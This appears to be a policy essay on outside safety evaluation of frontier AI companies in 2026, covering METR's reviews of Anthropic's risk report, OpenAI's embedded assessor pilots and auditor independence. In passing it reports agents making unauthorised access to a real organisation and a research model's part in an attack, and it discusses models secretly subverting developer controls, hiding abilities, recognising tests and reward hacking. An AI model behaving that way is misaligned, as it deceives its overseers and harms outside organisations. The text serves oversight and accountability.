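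A small sample of records is poor evidence of safety because misconduct can be rare. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 involved unauthorised access to a real organisation. At that rate, an evaluator who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one such run, and would need to read about 70,000 for a 95% chance. If the host chose the sample, the evaluator could not calculate the chance. An evaluator who wants to find rare misconduct therefore needs to search the full records, using software to do most of the reading.

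External evaluators who work inside the host learn things that nobody would think to write down. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, and an evaluator sitting with them might have asked why the training was still running. The staff who knew did not ask, and an evaluator might not have either, but an outsider has less reason to worry about the deadline.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

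In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The claim covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic's most capable model at that date was Model 2, an internal model slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders who could test only released models could not have examined it.

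Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the argument on eight claims. The most important are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from a model that did misbehave. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models hiding abilities better or recognising tests more often than it believes.

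Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument held together and whether the evidence supported it, but could not compare that evidence with the original logs. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments did not change any of the conclusions.

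The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

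The reasons for the agreement matter more than the agreement itself, because one of them is the models' limited capability, and progress will remove that reason first. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, has a harmful aim and gets past the safeguards. In this invented example, the chance that the model is capable enough is 2%, and the chance that it gets past the safeguards is 50%. Someone who puts the chance of a harmful aim at 1% gets a total risk of 0.01%, and someone who puts it at 20% gets 0.2%. Both might call that low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the totals rise to 0.25% and 5%, and the two people no longer agree. METR's agreement about the July models is similarly weak evidence about their successors.

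The withheld examples are the strongest argument for letting outsiders see unpublished evidence. They made Anthropic's monitoring look worse, and readers of the public version could not have known they existed. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing them to a reviewer and letting the criticism appear. Its veto is still a problem, because readers who see one critical review cannot tell whether a host has blocked others.

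METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), draws on much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A dispute over a threshold is more useful to a regulator than a general doubt about method, because crossing a threshold is supposed to change what the company does.

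### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and said Anthropic was committing to it immediately. On 12 September Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

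Ten days later OpenAI published its proposed terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles and four areas of work. Assessors would check the evidence in a safety case, whether staff had followed the conditions in that case, and whether training rewarded deception. They would also attack the safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work. The company would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

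OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers; findings mainly for OpenAI's own staff, with some publication |
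| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second project on monitoring agreed in outline |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |

Apollo Research has the broadest role. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert its own or its successors' controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI phrases these as claims for Apollo to assess, such as that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear example would disprove that claim, but Apollo could support it only by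 searching most of the internal records.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the six-week project. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from past runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each team member, provides the computers and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

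OpenAI can keep findings from the public in three ways:

- **Redactions.** It can ask assessors to remove confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion. Under Apollo's terms it cannot do this simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.
- **Internal models.** Transluce cannot publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.
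- **Conversations with staff.** Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can disclose a refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.

The restriction on internal models is the most serious. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so under the same terms Transluce could have studied it for six weeks and published none of the results. The OpenAI Foundation's SSC will receive an unredacted report, which is a safeguard, but the SSC has no known staff to follow up on a long technical document.

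Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or raise a concern with the SSC directly. Few outsiders have ever had a formal route to the people who can stop a release. If the SSC used what it heard, that route could do more good than the public reports.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics complained as soon as the details appeared. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

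Staff may be especially reluctant to start such a conversation now. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, which the researchers deny. An engineer with doubts about a training run would have to trust that talking to an approved outsider would be treated differently.

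OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

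Hosts have good reasons to limit assessors' access. Visitors add to the risk of theft, as the contractor incident at Anthropic showed, and Slack messages contain personnel matters and customers' secrets as well as safety discussions. A six-week trial with one small team is a sensible way to find problems before a larger programme begins. These reasons justify logging what assessors read and keeping some channels closed, but they don't explain why an employee who wants to report a danger should have to do so with the company's knowledge.

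Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, so the critics are right that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise as worded. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and with credible partners, but he concludes that they do not fulfil the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires it to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and did not mention Altman's promise.

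The dispute worsened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and objected to an attempt to influence a decision during negotiations. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

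Part of the disagreement may be about timing. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, and Chen spoke only of the initial access. But access to one part of one training run could answer at most one of Apollo's four questions, what training encourages, and only for that model. Apollo would learn nothing from it about behaviour during internal use. If the scope does not widen, Apollo's most useful finding may be a list of what it could not assess. Its right to publish that list is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake a narrow check for a broad one.

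### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic made its pledge first and has since announced new terms for independent evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues note that they started their October review before that announcement and did not have the access it describes. METR's November review came closer to that level of access, with extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

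Amodei had promised a permanent team that would check day-to-day compliance and report incidents. The November review of the risk report fulfils the part of that promise that concerns evidence, but even a deep review ends, and the promise also calls for continuous presence. The METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows that the company can accommodate such a person, but that visit lasted weeks and came before the pledge. Continuous presence requires a team that is on site when something goes wrong and can report an incident without waiting for an invitation to review it.

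### What makes an auditor independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. The point about authority is the stronger one, because a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor, a difference that Amodei's comparison leaves out.

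Financial auditing is the obvious model because it has dealt for much longer with auditors who depend on the companies they examine. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25m for auditing and another $27m for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which took the choice of auditor away from managers and banned auditors from doing most consulting for the companies they audit.

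| | Accounts of a listed US company | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | A stronger arrangement for a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, at a fee its audit committee sets | Transluce pays its own staff; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A fund that all frontier hosts must pay into |
| Who appoints | A committee of independent directors | OpenAI agrees the project and approves each assessor | The board's safety committee, from a list that a public body approves |
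| Who can end it | The committee; the company must disclose a dismissal to investors | It lasts six weeks, and the terms of the next stage are open | The committee, with published reasons |
| Who may publish | The auditor signs an opinion that the company must publish | Transluce, after redactions and without results on internal models | The auditor; a regulator sees the unredacted version |

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one conflict of interest, but it still needs access to do its work and may lose its next project if it offends a host. It also depends on donors, which limits how many people it can hire. A common fund would ease both problems. If each of the Accord's six signatories contributed $20m a year, the fund could pay 240 specialists $500,000 each, and no single company could punish an honest report by cutting the budget. The companies would still have to let the specialists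 in, so the scheme would need a law or a contract that they could not easily cancel.

An assessor may also hope to work for the host or be bought by it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description because the assessment's main readers are the client's own researchers. Such work can make models safer without telling the public much. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which are a common way to limit moves between an assessor and the company it has assessed.

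The comparison with accounting fails in several ways. The law requires listed companies to be audited, so they can change auditors but cannot go without one. No American law requires a safety audit. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it must let outsiders audit its revenue every year, but outside checks of its models' safety depend mostly on its own promises.

Accountants also have detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt. A one-page opinion is useful because readers know which rules the auditor applied. Safety has no similar standards, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the independent report on the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that investigators behave more like scientists, looking for evidence on the important questions and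 publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards, and readers could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

Her last reason is the most important for independence. Outsiders cannot watch an evaluator at work inside a host, so they can judge it only by what it publishes. They learn little about the host or the evaluator from an opinion with the evidence removed. OpenAI's approach, in which assessors test the claims in a safety case, will become more useful as those claims become more exact. For now, METR's freedom to choose its own questions within a training run is probably more useful than a list of claims to check, even though METR has only one run to examine.

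A financial audit mostly covers the past, so it stays valid if the company later opens a new factory. People rely on a safety audit to tell them what a model will do next month, and it can be out of date when the next training run finishes. Hosts that release models every few months therefore need evaluators who stay on, which makes independence harder because people who work beside the same engineers for a year tend to become their friends. Banks and audit firms deal with this by rotating staff, and an AI evaluator could do the same if it had enough qualified people.

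Strict rules about friendship would currently exclude many of the few people able to do the work. It seems better to ban financial interests and close family ties, require evaluators to publish their other connections, and have a second organisation repeat the most important assessments.

### Public ratings

People without special access can consult ratings, the best known of which is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In its 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts gave companies letter grades in six areas, based on public documents and answers to a questionnaire. One area was governance and accountability, but the panel did not grade security separately.

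In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the other five did better than a D. These grades predate the Hugging Face attack, the Accord and the embedded pilots, so they are a poor guide to how the companies compare a year later.

In the questionnaire, companies disclose some facts that they might not otherwise publish in one place. For the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether outsiders had tested each company's model before release. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said that they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. An answer like that is fairly reliable because the testers could contradict it, but no outsiders are in a position to contradict an answer about how quickly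 staff respond to an alarm.

A grade based on public documents partly measures how much a company writes. A host could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, and the panel might not notice because its members cannot inspect the training runs. Another host could protect its weights very well but get little credit because it withholds details that would help a thief. Honest disclosure can also hurt a company. The fourth hacking incident makes Anthropic's record look worse, but the public knows about it because the company looked for it and reported it.

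Averages also hide single failures. If an A counts as 4 points and an F as 0, a company with five As and one F would average 3.3, roughly a B+. If the F were for security, a thief could still take the weights. Anyone using the index to choose where to work, invest or place a research grant should look at the lowest grade before the overall one. A low grade for a missing framework is good evidence because the panel can see that the framework does not exist. A high grade is a reason to ask the company for the test results and incident records behind it.
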